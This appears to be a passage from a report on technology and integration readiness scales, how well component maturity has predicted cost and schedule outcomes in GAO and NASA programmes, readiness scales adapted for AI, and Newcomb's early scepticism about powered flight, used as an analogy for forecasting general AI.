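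Between levels 4 and 7, the engineers give up control of the test conditions and begin testing the camera alongside other components. Olechowski and colleagues cite evidence that US defence programmes that started system development with technology below level 7 tended to run late and over budget.

### A level holds for one part in one setting

Under NASA's handbook, a component keeps level 9 only if an identical unit has worked in an identical configuration and environment. In the flowchart that Olechowski and colleagues reproduce, a unit that has worked in the same environment but in a different configuration goes back to level 5. By that rule, Ariane 4's inertial reference system would have lost its level 9 when engineers put it into the design of Ariane 5, even if the unit itself was unchanged.

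Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make the same point with driverless trains, which can be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway. A rating of TRL 9 is incomplete without a stated setting.

Users of the scale disagree about how far one less mature part should lower the level of a whole system. If engineers replace a small part of a level 9 vehicle with a less mature one, NASA's guidance suggests that the whole vehicle drops to the new part's level, but a NASA interviewee told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering the question. Levels can also decay over time. Richard Overstreet, who develops atomic clocks at the chipmaker Microchip, said that if nobody buys a mature clock for five years, its readiness eventually becomes zero. He was speaking at a workshop that the US Army requested in April 2024, recorded in the National Academies' *Integration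 Readiness Levels* (2024).

### How hard is the next step?

Steven Hirshorn, chief engineer of NASA's aeronautics directorate, told the workshop that a TRL measures how mature a technology is, but not how difficult it will be to mature it further. NASA has a separate rating for that, called the "advancement degree of difficulty."

An engineering manager at BP gave Olechowski and colleagues an example of a low TRL that was easy to raise. A blowout preventer, the stack of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency, needed new outlet valves that nobody had tested under the sea. The valves were at TRL 3, which put the whole preventer at TRL 3 and alarmed the management. But the engineers could reach TRL 5 quickly and with little effort by testing the valves in a pressure chamber. Another part at TRL 3 might need a material that doesn't exist yet. For one project, BP's managers received a chart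 that sorted more than 500 components by both TRL and difficulty, the most sophisticated display the researchers found at the seven organisations they studied.

The steps between readiness levels have no common size, so forecasters cannot assume from the scale that a technology will keep climbing at the same rate. A technology that went from level 3 to level 6 in three years may not take another three to reach level 9.

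### Grading the connections

Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, argued that a list of technology readiness levels (TRLs) leaves out the connections between technologies. They cited NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, in which engineers had independently evaluated two technologies that could each have had a high TRL. One used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

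Their remedy was the integration readiness level (IRL), a nine-step scale for the connection between two parts. At level 1, engineers have only identified an interface, the medium through which the parts will connect. At level 2 the parts can influence each other, and at level 3 they can exchange data that each can interpret. Level 4 adds a check that the data received are the data sent, and level 5 adds control over starting and ending the exchange. At level 6 the parts can specify what they exchange, label its units and translate between formats. At level 7 the connection meets its performance and reliability requirements. At level 8 it has worked in a demonstration of the whole system, and at level 9 in actual use.

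The integration readiness scale includes unit labels only from level 6, so two programs at level 4 could exchange numbers without error and still cause the loss of a spacecraft because they use different units. Sauser and colleagues observe that many failed integrations never get past level 3 because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated if they can exchange information.

*Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) cites case studies of the Mars Climate Orbiter, Ariane 5 and two Hubble Space Telescope systems in which IRLs would have revealed immature connections that earlier integration scales missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the scale finds problems, because its own developers did the studies and already knew that the systems had run into trouble. A fairer test would grade systems before anyone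 knew how they turned out.

### Calculating a system readiness level

Sauser and colleagues then combined the two scales into a system readiness level (SRL), a number between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Complex System Development Maturity* (Michaud, Gentile and colleagues, 2008), which applies the method to equipment for a US Navy ship, gives an example with three parts. Part 1 is at TRL 9, and parts 2 and 3 are at TRL 6. The connection between parts 1 and 2 is at IRL 1, the one between parts 2 and 3 is at IRL 7, and parts 1 and 3 have no connection.

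The first step is to divide every level by 9. The TRLs become 1, 0.67 and 0.67, and the connections become 0.11 and 0.78. A missing connection counts as 0. Each part also gets a connection to itself, which always counts as 1.

For each part, the method then multiplies every connection by the TRL of the part at its other end, adds up the products, and divides by the number of connections, including the part's connection to itself. In symbols, the score of part i is

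SRLi = (IRLi1 × TRL1 + IRLi2 × TRL2 + … + IRLin × TRLn) / mi

where mi is the number of connections that part i has.

| Part | Sum of products | Connections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 + 0.11 × 0.67 = 1.07 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.11 × 1 + 1 × 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67 = 1.30 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.78 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.67 = 1.19 | 2 | 0.59 |

The composite SRL is the average of the three scores, (0.54 + 0.43 + 0.59) / 3 = 0.52. Sauser and colleagues propose a table of phases in which scores from 0.40 to 0.59 fall under "technology development", when a programme is still reducing technical risk and choosing what to integrate. They derived the table's ranges from sample systems and were still validating them.

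The scores of individual parts can be more informative than the average. In a naval system with 20 technologies and a composite score of 0.76, one technology was at TRL 9 but had only two connections to other parts, both at IRL 5. It scored 0.58, which put it a phase behind the system, but a manager looking only at TRLs would have thought it was finished.

### Can anyone multiply ranks?

Readiness levels are ranks, but the arithmetic treats them as quantities. Level 6 is higher than level 3, but not necessarily twice as ready. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, concluded that matrix operations on such data are "meaningless" and that the index could mislead the people running a programme.

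Even a plain average has this difficulty. Suppose one pair of parts has TRLs of 9 and 3 and another has 5 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 6 against 5. If the fifth step is renumbered as 7 and the steps above it as 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, the order of the steps stays the same, so the new numbers contain the same information. But the second pair now has the higher average, 7 against 6. The ranking of the pairs depends on how the steps are numbered, so it isn't a fact about the parts.

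Multiplication can also make a part look readier than it is. Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, added a perfect connection between parts 1 and 3 of the three-part example. This connection to a mature neighbour raised part 3's score from 0.59 to 0.73, although its own TRL is only 0.67 on the same scale.

Very different projects can also get the same composite score. Two parts at TRL 9 with a connection at IRL 1 score 0.56, and so do two parts at TRL 6 with a connection at IRL 6. In the first project, both parts have been proven elsewhere, but nearly all the work of joining them remains. In the second, two prototypes already exchange labelled data. Anyone who infers a general system from separate abilities is usually looking at something like the first project.

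Sauser and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also turns ranks into numbers, and accepted that comparing different systems' scores was questionable. They intended the SRL for tracking a single system over time, alongside the scores of its parts. Kujawski replied that a grade average lets strong subjects make up for a weak one, whereas a project with an unready critical technology shouldn't automatically move on. Kujawski added that, unlike the SRL, a grade average doesn't multiply scores together.

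Brian Sauser also replied by email in September 2010, after seeing the slides in advance. He wrote that he could present counter-arguments, and that the index "has been working well with all of our customers and stakeholders". The passages Kujawski printed do not address the criticism of the mathematics. Satisfied users are some evidence that the exercise is useful, but listing every connection and arguing over each one would help a programme whatever formula it used afterwards. A forecaster would do better to ask for that list and ignore the composite index.

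### Taking the minimum

Kujawski's alternative is to report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL. The three-part example gives (6, 1), where the 1 means that two of the parts have only an identified interface between them. Because levels are ranks, the minimum depends only on their order, and renumbering them in the same order doesn't change which part or connection is lowest.

Grading a system by its lowest-rated part also has drawbacks. BP's blowout preventer was rated TRL 3 because of valves that were easy to fix. The minimum also doesn't reflect the number of weak parts, so a system with one part at level 6 gets the same grade as a system with fifty, although by the product rule the second has many more chances to fail. Kujawski conceded that no such summary estimates cost or schedule, and preferred a quantitative analysis of the risks.

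Neither method can detect a connection that is missing from the diagram. If the engineers in the three-part example forgot that parts 1 and 2 had to be connected, the composite would rise from 0.52 to 0.73 and the minimum from (6, 1) to (6, 7). If the chess engine, protein predictor, language model and their shared router were all at TRL 9, and each link to the router were at IRL 9, the system would have a perfect SRL of 1 but still be unable to do a job that needs two abilities at once. The scales grade the design as drawn and don't measure whether it would make a general system.

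### What users of the scales complain about

Olechowski and colleagues identified 15 complaints in their interviews. Some were about the graders. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer might demand a particular test where another would accept a simulation. Interviewees also repeatedly raised problems with connections. A BP technology manager with 18 years in the industry blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes. John Deere's engineers had tried the SRL and dropped it: "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

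*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) asked 167 people which complaints about technology readiness levels mattered most. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five complaints and picked the most and least critical in each set. The top four were integration, the maturity of interfaces, changes to an existing system or its environment, and the lack of a measure for the whole system. *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) likewise reported that complaints about system complexity ranked highest, although researchers had already proposed remedies. About three-quarters of the 2016 respondents belonged to a professional society for systems engineers, whose job is largely integration, so people who design single components might have ranked the complaints differently.

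Comments at the 2024 workshop may explain why the remedies haven't caught on. Hirshorn counted 41 readiness and maturity scales in use, of which only the TRL is NASA policy. NASA checks integration mainly through interface specifications and rigorous testing. When asked about an equation for combining the levels, Hirshorn called it impractical, and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory added that a single formula could be dangerous because the right weights vary between missions.

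A retired Boeing executive reported that IRLs had helped his teams find problems at key interfaces early. Many participants liked having the scale as a shared vocabulary but worried about it becoming a requirement. One of them, James Thomsen, observed that the Pentagon already treats TRLs as an "up-down vote" on programmes, with money and careers at stake. Grades are likely to drift upwards when so much depends on them, which is a reason for caution when a company announces the readiness of its own product.

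### Do TRLs already cover integration?

Paul Gaffney, the retired vice admiral who chaired the workshop's planning committee, asked why anyone needed IRLs when the guidance on TRLs could be changed instead. He cited GAO's *TRA Guide*, the US government auditors' handbook on readiness assessment, which he said mentions integration many times and reports that many experts think TRLs already capture it. Robert Larino of the Defense Department replied that separate measures break a complex system into manageable pieces, and that a single measure covering too much carries more risk. According to Olechowski and colleagues, Jimenez and Mavris support the approach Gaffney suggested. They treat integration as one aspect of a technology's readiness and would include it in the description of each TRL.

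The TRL definitions account for integration up to a point. Level 6 requires a prototype of a system or subsystem, and level 9 requires a technology to work with the other parts of its system. Even Sauser's table lists integration as a requirement for TRL 9. But the level reflects only the system in which the part earned it. When someone moves the part into a new system, its old TRL contains no information about the new connections, unless the assessors apply NASA's demotion rule strictly. Inferring that a whole is feasible from separately demonstrated parts always involves moving them, so the inference requires either strict use of that rule or a separate grade for each connection.

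### Readiness scales for AI

Scott Fisher, who led integration for the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the workshop that the generic IRLs don't help at all with AI systems. Another panellist said that a readiness level of 8 doesn't mean the same thing for AI as it does for hardware.

Browne and Bailey (2025) explain in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas a target-recognition model might excel in clear weather and fail in fog. A model can therefore reach TRL 7 as a working prototype in the field and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose adding five gates to the usual levels, covering alignment with commanders' intentions, evidence from testing, governance, data and the readiness of the human operators.

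Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) and added a second axis for generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions a technology must handle. For each degree of generality, they estimated the highest TRL that any team had reached and asked a panel of specialists to check the estimates. Readiness mostly fell as generality increased. Expert systems, which are programs that reason from stored rules, had reached TRL 9 with narrow, fixed knowledge, but only a very low level with broad knowledge and common sense. Robot vacuum cleaners were at TRL 9 because their makers had limited the job to floors. A robot that also picks up objects, puts them back and cleans other surfaces around people and pets would be much less ready.

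Those grades date from 2020 to 2022, and the one for broad knowledge is out of date because people now routinely use general-purpose language models to answer questions on almost any subject. That progress came from training large models on text and owed little to the older rule-based programs. So the low grade for broad knowledge didn't mean that broad ability was far off, and the level 9 for narrow knowledge did little to help predict when or how broad ability would arrive.

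Lavin and colleagues designed a scale specifically for machine learning, with ten levels from 0 to 9. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes its main features: a review panel must approve each step up, a project can officially move back down, and a system's level equals the lowest level among its essential parts.

In August 2026 Vasquez and colleagues merged this scale with the European one and a third framework into a Unified AI Readiness Level, which also has nine steps. A benchmark result with defined metrics earns level 3, and many claims that AI has matched people at some task rest on such results. Integrating components in a controlled setting earns level 4, and validation on real, representative data earns level 5. Level 9 requires sustained operation with monitoring for changes in the data. An explicit gap, such as doubt about whether the developers may legally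 use their data, limits the level however good the experiments are. A system built on a mature pretrained model doesn't inherit that model's level.

RAIL is a panel of language-model agents that classifies a project by applying these rules to its description. Its developers tried it on ten graduate theses. RAIL gave them an average level of 4.5, while a single language model using the European scale gave them 6.2. The single model rated one thesis 7, the level for an operational prototype, because an algorithm had reconstructed one object with a real camera. RAIL rated it 5. It's hard to believe that six of the ten theses had reached operational prototypes, as the single model's ratings imply, but no expert grades existed for comparison, so the trial can't show that RAIL is more accurate.

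### One ability at two breadths

The unified scale grades each project at the breadth it claims. Imagine a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A group of hospitals has used it daily for two years on adult patients, a regulator has approved it, and engineers watch for changes in its error rate. For the claim "finds pneumonia in adults at these hospitals", the program is at level 9. (Without the approval it could get no higher than 7, because medicine is a regulated field.)

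Now suppose that the developer advertises it as a program that reads any X-ray from any hospital. The evidence for that claim is that it beat an earlier program on a public collection of images of limbs and spines. That is a benchmark result, so the same software is at level 3 for the broad claim. Its two years of reliable service add almost no support, because they provide little evidence of how well it reads X-rays of broken wrists.

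A claim to general ability is the broadest of all. A system built from ten narrow programs at level 9 does not automatically reach level 9 itself, because it is only as ready as its newest essential part, which would probably be the controller. A single general-purpose model may have no separate parts to grade, and its level depends even more on how the claim is worded. A coding agent in daily use could deserve a 9 for short jobs that a developer checks, but a far lower level for unfamiliar, unsupervised projects that last a month.

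## How well component maturity has predicted system outcomes

Readiness levels help a forecaster only if systems built from mature parts turn out better than systems built from immature ones. The main evidence comes from American weapons and spacecraft programmes. Managers could say how mature the important parts were at the start, and each programme had an official budget and delivery date to compare with the results.

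### Twenty-three technologies, four outcomes

*Best Practices* (1999), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 23 technologies, four from commercial products and 19 from five weapons programmes. GAO asked managers what technology readiness level (TRL) each technology had reached when it entered a product's design, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. Programmes that launched with key technologies at levels 6 to 8 met their cost, schedule and performance goals, or were on course to. Those that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns.

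The sample is much smaller than 23 because several technologies went into the same product and only four products were far enough along to have results.

| Product | TRLs of its new technologies at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
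| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

This compares two products with two others. GAO chose the commercial firms because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and it deliberately included weapons programmes with known problems. The managers graded their technologies in hindsight, when many knew how development had gone. GAO also acknowledged that the Comanche's troubles had other causes, including changes to its scope and funding.

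The histories of the individual technologies are more persuasive than the comparison. BAT was supposed to find tanks by their sound, but its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies when the programme began, and the Army didn't build a prototype for more than six years. The Comanche's designers wanted to replace separate radios and navigation units with modules sharing one processor, but the contractor struggled to get the modules working simultaneously within the size and weight limits.

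Waiting for technology to mature before starting a product could also take a long time. Ford worked on voice control for more than ten years before putting it in a Jaguar, and Hughes waited over ten years for its solar cells. The products' schedules leave out those years, so a forecaster estimating when a capability will arrive has to add them.

### Cost growth in weapons programmes

GAO later made the comparison for far more programmes. It called a programme mature if all its critical technologies (the new ones it depended on) had reached TRL 7 when development started. For satellites it accepted TRL 6, because testing in space is difficult. The table combines GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports from 2006 and 2007.

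| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes assessed | 52 | 62 |
| Share that started mature | 10% | 16% |
| Growth in development cost, mature start | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Growth in development cost, immature start | 34.9% | 32.3% |
| Growth in cost per unit, mature start | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Growth in cost per unit, immature start | Nearly 27% | 30% |

In 2007, the programmes that started with mature components were less than a month late on average, while the others were more than 20 months late.

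These differences are big, but they rest on few mature programmes, about five of 52 (10%) in one group and about ten of 62 (16%) in the other. The averages also give expensive programmes more weight, so the Joint Strike Fighter, at $206 billion, counts for far more than a small radio project. When GAO weighted all programmes equally in 2007, the gap in development cost widened to 56% against 7%, while the gap in cost per unit narrowed to 31% against 21%. So a few very expensive programmes account for much of the gap in unit cost, but not for the gap in development cost.

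The Pentagon's own standard was lower, requiring only a demonstration in a relevant environment (TRL 6). Programmes that met it had development cost growth of 18.8% in the 2006 report and 8.4% in the 2007 report. The figure is too unstable to use as a parameter in a forecast, because it fell by more than half in a year with no change in the standard.

GAO took most of the readiness levels from the programme offices without checking them, and said a detailed review might have changed some. Many of the programmes were also unfinished. Among 29 that had completed development, costs had grown by 28.3%, and about 20 percentage points of that came after the average date of the main design review. A programme with little cost growth halfway through may therefore still see large increases later.

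It's also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from maturity itself. A team that uses only proven technology has often chosen an easier project, such as an upgrade to an existing aircraft. A careful manager may both insist on mature parts and write realistic budgets. The averages don't separate these explanations, so a manager can't use them to estimate how much money a particular programme would save by waiting. This matters less to a forecaster, because low maturity can be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause the poor outcomes.

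### Delays in NASA programmes

In *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) calculated the relative slip of 28 NASA programmes, meaning the extra time each took divided by the time originally planned. A programme planned for four years that took six has a slip of 50%.

They also needed a single TRL for each programme, so they started with an average of its components' levels, weighted by their shares of the cost, and rounded it down, so that 4.62 became 4. They reasoned that the least mature of the expensive components would delay the rest.

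| TRL at start | Average slip | Slip on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

On these averages, a five-year plan that began at TRL 4 took nearly nine years, and one that began at TRL 8 took about five years and four months. The fitted curve is

average slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

and its R-squared is 0.94. R-squared measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers a model accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it. It would be easy to read 0.94 as meaning that TRL accounts for 94% of the variation in how late NASA's programmes were. But Dubos and colleagues fitted the curve to the five averages in the table, and averaging had already removed the differences between programmes at the same level.

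Those differences were large. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. The worst slips were about two and a half times the average, and a second curve fitted to them gives slips of roughly 210% at TRL 4 and 21% at TRL 8.

A made-up sample shows how much averaging can raise R-squared. Suppose there were six programmes at each of five levels, with slips spread evenly from zero to twice the average for that level. A curve that passed exactly through the five averages would have an R-squared of 1 for those averages, but it would account for only about 43% of the variation among the 30 individual programmes. TRL would still be informative, but other factors would account for most of the variation. Dubos and colleagues suggested the system's complexity and its manager's experience as such factors, and they advised caution about the 0.94 because the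 sample was small.

Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the 28 programmes and several of Dubos and colleagues' claims about the link between TRL and schedule risk, the probability distributions and the modelling.

The original paper's numbers give some reason to doubt the distributions it used. To recommend safety margins, Dubos and colleagues assumed that slips at each level follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a programme starting at TRL 6 would need a margin of 43% for an 80% chance of finishing in time. But slips that range from zero to two and a half times the average don't fit a bell curve, which is symmetrical. The researchers acknowledged that they had too little data to know the right distribution and had chosen this one to illustrate the method.

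Averaging the levels is another weakness because, like the system readiness level, it treats ranks as quantities. *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (Conrow, 2011) and *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) both describe this limit. Weighting by cost is also a problem because a cheap part can delay an expensive spacecraft. If 90% of the budget goes to parts at TRL 8 and 10% to an instrument at TRL 3, the average is 7.5, and the spacecraft counts as a 7. The average slip at that level is 19%, which could be far too optimistic if nobody knows how to finish the instrument.

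*Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* (Dubos and Saleh, 2010) treats a spacecraft as a collection of instruments instead of using a single average, and models how the number of instruments and the mix of their TRLs affect the delivery date. The number matters whenever a launch has to wait for the slowest instrument. If each of five instruments has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, all five will be ready on time only 33% of the time. This calculation applies the product rule to lateness and doesn't cover whether the instruments will work together once they arrive.

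### Two studies that complicate the picture

Katz and colleagues (2015) studied weapons in the main phase of engineering development. *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs* (Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues, 2021) reports that the study found systems at TRL 7 or above at the start of the phase were less likely to fall behind schedule, but found no relationship between TRL and changes in cost. These results agree with GAO's on delay but not on cost.

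Ritschel and colleagues then studied earlier-stage research programmes in Air Force laboratories, which supply technology to later weapons. Programmes with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. Taken at face value, the cost result is the opposite of GAO's.

I think the timing of the measurements explains much of this conflict.

GAO graded technologies at the start of a programme, whereas several of the measures in Ritschel and colleagues record the final TRL or whether the level rose. A laboratory that keeps paying until a technology matures will have both a high final TRL and a large overrun, while one that gives up early will have neither. Ritschel and colleagues suggest that managers of aerospace programmes may similarly add money and time to keep a maturing technology on track. They also cite Linick (2017), who found that the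 share of development cost rose at an increasing rate as TRLs went up.

The study has statistical limits too. Ritschel and colleagues kept 43 of 165 programmes. They dropped 64 for missing cost details, 10 because their directorates had too few programmes, and 48 because they were less than 92.5% complete. They sorted the rest into many two-by-two tables, for example by whether cost growth and TRL were each above or below a certain level. They ran 19 such tests on the choice of directorate alone, with a 10% significance threshold for noting a possible relationship. About two of those 19 would pass by chance even if no relationships existed. The researchers warned about this and reserved detailed analysis for results that passed a 1% threshold.

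Across these studies, mature technology is linked more consistently with finishing on time than with cost. But the studies measure maturity at different times and in different kinds of project, so their agreement about delay is weaker evidence than several repetitions of one study would be.

### Complete systems under test

Mature components don't guarantee a working system. In 1999 GAO counted the Marines' amphibious assault vehicle among its encouraging military cases. The vehicle, later renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, had stayed within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates. By 2007 its technologies were mature and its design was stable, but GAO reported that tests before production had shown it to be unreliable. The programme had to delay production and improve the design.

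The Army began developing the Aerial Common Sensor, a reconnaissance aircraft, in 2004. Five months later, the contractor reported that the equipment would be too heavy for the chosen aircraft's structure, and the Army ended the contract in January 2006. Only one of the six critical technologies had been mature at the start, which is the usual warning sign. But maturing the other five wouldn't necessarily have made them lighter, and a separate TRL for each can't show whether their combined weight is too much. According to GAO, a review team blamed weak management, missing specifications for subcontractors and too little early work on integration.

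Sometimes nobody has tested the combination. By 2007 the Navy's Aegis missile-defence system had passed several missile-tracking tests. It was also meant to supply tracking data to a separate system of ground-based interceptors, but nobody had yet tested the two together in an end-to-end flight. GAO also asked programmes when they would first test a complete, production-standard prototype in its intended environment. Of the 32 that answered, only 47% had tested one or planned to before deciding to start production.

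The Pentagon eventually tests complete weapons with ordinary troops under realistic conditions. Testers judge whether a weapon is effective (it accomplishes its mission) and suitable (troops can keep it working in service). The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2008 that about half of the programmes that finished these tests fell short on at least one of these measures. This result is more relevant to a forecaster than any figure for cost growth, because it concerns whether the whole system worked. But it doesn't compare systems that had mature parts with systems that didn't, and engineers may be able to fix the fault behind a poor rating.

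### The 2026 assessment

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Since 2018, some programmes have used a fast track that is supposed to produce a working prototype or begin fielding a weapon within five years. Of the 40 that entered between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, some at TRL 3 or 4. GAO compared the technologies of eight programmes currently on the track, and seven still had immature ones.

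The F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also used the fast track, but is now expected to take 14 years from its start to provide an initial capability. GAO presents the fighter as an example of what mature technology makes possible. But the fighter is a new version of an aircraft that has flown for decades, so its modest goal may have contributed as much to its success as its mature technology.

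Immature technologies can also go unnoticed because a programme hasn't looked for them. Eleven fast-track programmes began without identifying any critical technologies. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme identified its own only in the latest assessment, seven years after joining the track, and several were immature. Until then, a list of its known immature technologies would have been empty.

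The conventional programmes are slow as well. The 43 that had delivered an initial capability took 11 years on average, and the 17 that had a delivery date but hadn't yet delivered expected to take more than 12. GAO expects the average to rise further, because several programmes have postponed important tests without postponing delivery.

### Programmes that drop out of the data

Most of these studies measure how late or expensive a programme was, which leaves out programmes that never finished. Dubos and colleagues needed a final duration for each spacecraft, so their sample couldn't include any that NASA abandoned. Ritschel and colleagues excluded programmes that were far from complete. GAO sent questionnaires to 72 programmes for its 2026 report, then left two of them out of its individual assessments because the Pentagon had cancelled them. Its average delivery time also omits six programmes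 so delayed that they had no current delivery date.

Suppose that 100 programmes start with mature parts and 100 with immature ones. Ten of the first group and 40 of the second are cancelled. Among the survivors, costs grow by 5% in the first group and 35% in the second. A study of the survivors would report this difference in cost growth, which looks much like GAO's result. But a forecaster needs the completion rates, 90% and 60%, which can't be calculated from the cost growth.

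In that example, ignoring cancellations makes immature parts look less harmful than they are. Selection before programmes start can also bias the data. Officials reject many proposals, and they may approve immature technology only when the project is unusually promising or has a generous budget. The immature programmes in the data would then be more likely to succeed than the ones that never started.

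Programmes are sometimes cancelled for reasons other than failed components. GAO's 2026 report describes three programmes that had ended or were about to. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete or redundant systems. The new ground control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when an Air Force official recommended cancelling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the system's developers weren't acting on feedback from users. GAO attributes all three endings to long delays caused by development problems, but it doesn't give a low TRL as the main reason for any of them.

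### The chance that the whole works

Inferring a general system's feasibility from separate abilities requires knowing how likely a whole system is to work when all its parts do. None of these studies estimates that probability. The GAO and NASA data cover cost and delay, and the Defense Science Board's figure combines systems whose parts were mature with systems whose parts were not.

A rough calculation can at least narrow the range. In both 2006 and 2007, GAO found that about a third of programmes still had immature technologies at the decision to start production. If the same was true of the programmes behind the Defense Science Board's figure, about 67 out of every 100 would have had mature technologies, and about 50 would have earned both ratings.

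The success rate of the 67 mature programmes was between 25%, if all 33 immature programmes were among the 50 successes, and 75%, if none were. Immature technology is unlikely to have helped, so the mature programmes probably did at least as well as the overall average of 50%, which narrows the range to about 50% to 75%.

This range is a bound built from two different samples, not a measurement. Some programmes will have finished maturing their technologies between the production decision and the test, which would lower the top of the range. Counting programmes that ended before the test would lower it further, while counting faults that engineers later fixed would raise it. Still, the range suggests that a complete weapon with mature critical technologies had a substantial chance of falling short at its first full trial, even after years of joint design and testing.

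### How far weapons and spacecraft resemble AI

Like a large weapons programme, general AI may need several new technologies to work together, depends heavily on software, and may have weaknesses that appear only when someone tries the whole system on a realistic job. It's therefore reasonable to expect immature parts to cause delays in AI too, but there is much less reason to expect delays of the same size.

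One obstacle to applying these percentages to general AI is that they measure delay against an official plan. A slip of 78% means that NASA's engineers took 78% longer than they had estimated for a spacecraft they had already begun to design. General AI has no agreed design or official schedule, so the NASA data give no basis for multiplying the time a commentator predicts it will take by 1.78.

Testing is also much faster and cheaper in software. A team can run copies of an AI system on thousands of jobs in a day, then change it and try again, whereas a failed flight test can destroy a prototype and set a program back months. This should make many integration problems quicker to find and fix, which is a good reason to think that weapons data overstate how long AI integration will take.

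Other differences make the weapons record too favourable a guide to general AI. Engineers on a weapons programme choose or design parts to fit together, usually to meet a written requirement, whereas the teams behind separately demonstrated AI abilities mostly worked towards unrelated goals. Most of the weapons programmes also aimed to improve on an existing kind of system, such as a helicopter, frigate or satellite. Their designers knew from earlier models which parts they needed, but nobody has an equally reliable list for general intelligence.

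The comparison is weakest for a single general-purpose model. Dubos and colleagues could average the technology readiness levels of a spacecraft's components because each component had its own budget and test history, which a language model's ability to translate does not have. For such a model, the closest counterpart to these data would be a record of how often models that passed tests of separate skills later completed whole jobs that needed those skills together.

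## Feasibility reviews of aircraft, weapons and fusion

The programme statistics cover only projects that somebody had decided to start. Before deciding, officials and investors often ask experts whether existing parts can be combined into a working whole. Reviewers have answered that question about aircraft, atomic bombs, missiles, laser weapons and fusion, and enough time has passed to compare most of their answers with what happened.

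### Newcomb and the flying machine

In September 1901, *McClure's Magazine* published *Is the Airship Coming?* by Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America. Newcomb asked whether invention alone, without some revolutionary discovery, could produce a flying machine, and answered that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". He was more emphatic in a second essay, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

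Several parts of mechanical flight had already been demonstrated. Hiram Maxim had run a steam-driven machine along a track fast enough for it to lift. In 1896 Samuel Langley had flown unmanned steam-powered models for more than half a mile. In a passage reprinted in Library of America (2013), Langley considered his share of the work finished because he had shown that mechanical flight was practicable and others could develop it commercially.

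Newcomb's main objection was that flight gets harder as machines get larger. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must support twice as much weight. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The scaling law is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the load on each square foot needs to fly only about 41% faster. Newcomb explains in the later essay, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, that a slightly tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. The limit was therefore an engine's power relative to its weight, which neither essay quantifies.

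The law also applies only to copies of one design. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb granted this, then asked how anyone would combine the forces of many small machines. He had pictured a wing made from a single stiff sheet of metal. The Wrights instead stiffened two cloth-covered wings, about 510 square feet in all, with struts and wire. They flew at roughly 45 feet per second with a 12-horsepower engine, using no new metal or force.

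Another objection was that a pilot who stopped would fall "a dead mass", but people had been landing gliders for years. Octave Chanute, an engineer who ran glider trials in the 1890s, writes in *Chanute Experiments* that the operator made only small movements except when landing. He also insisted on full-sized machines with a person aboard, because models seldom fly the same way twice and carry no one who can describe what happened.

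Newcomb concluded that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air, but he had examined only a few combinations. His reasoning is the reverse of inferring a general system from separate abilities, and it is just as invalid, because the failure of a few arrangements doesn't show that every arrangement fails.

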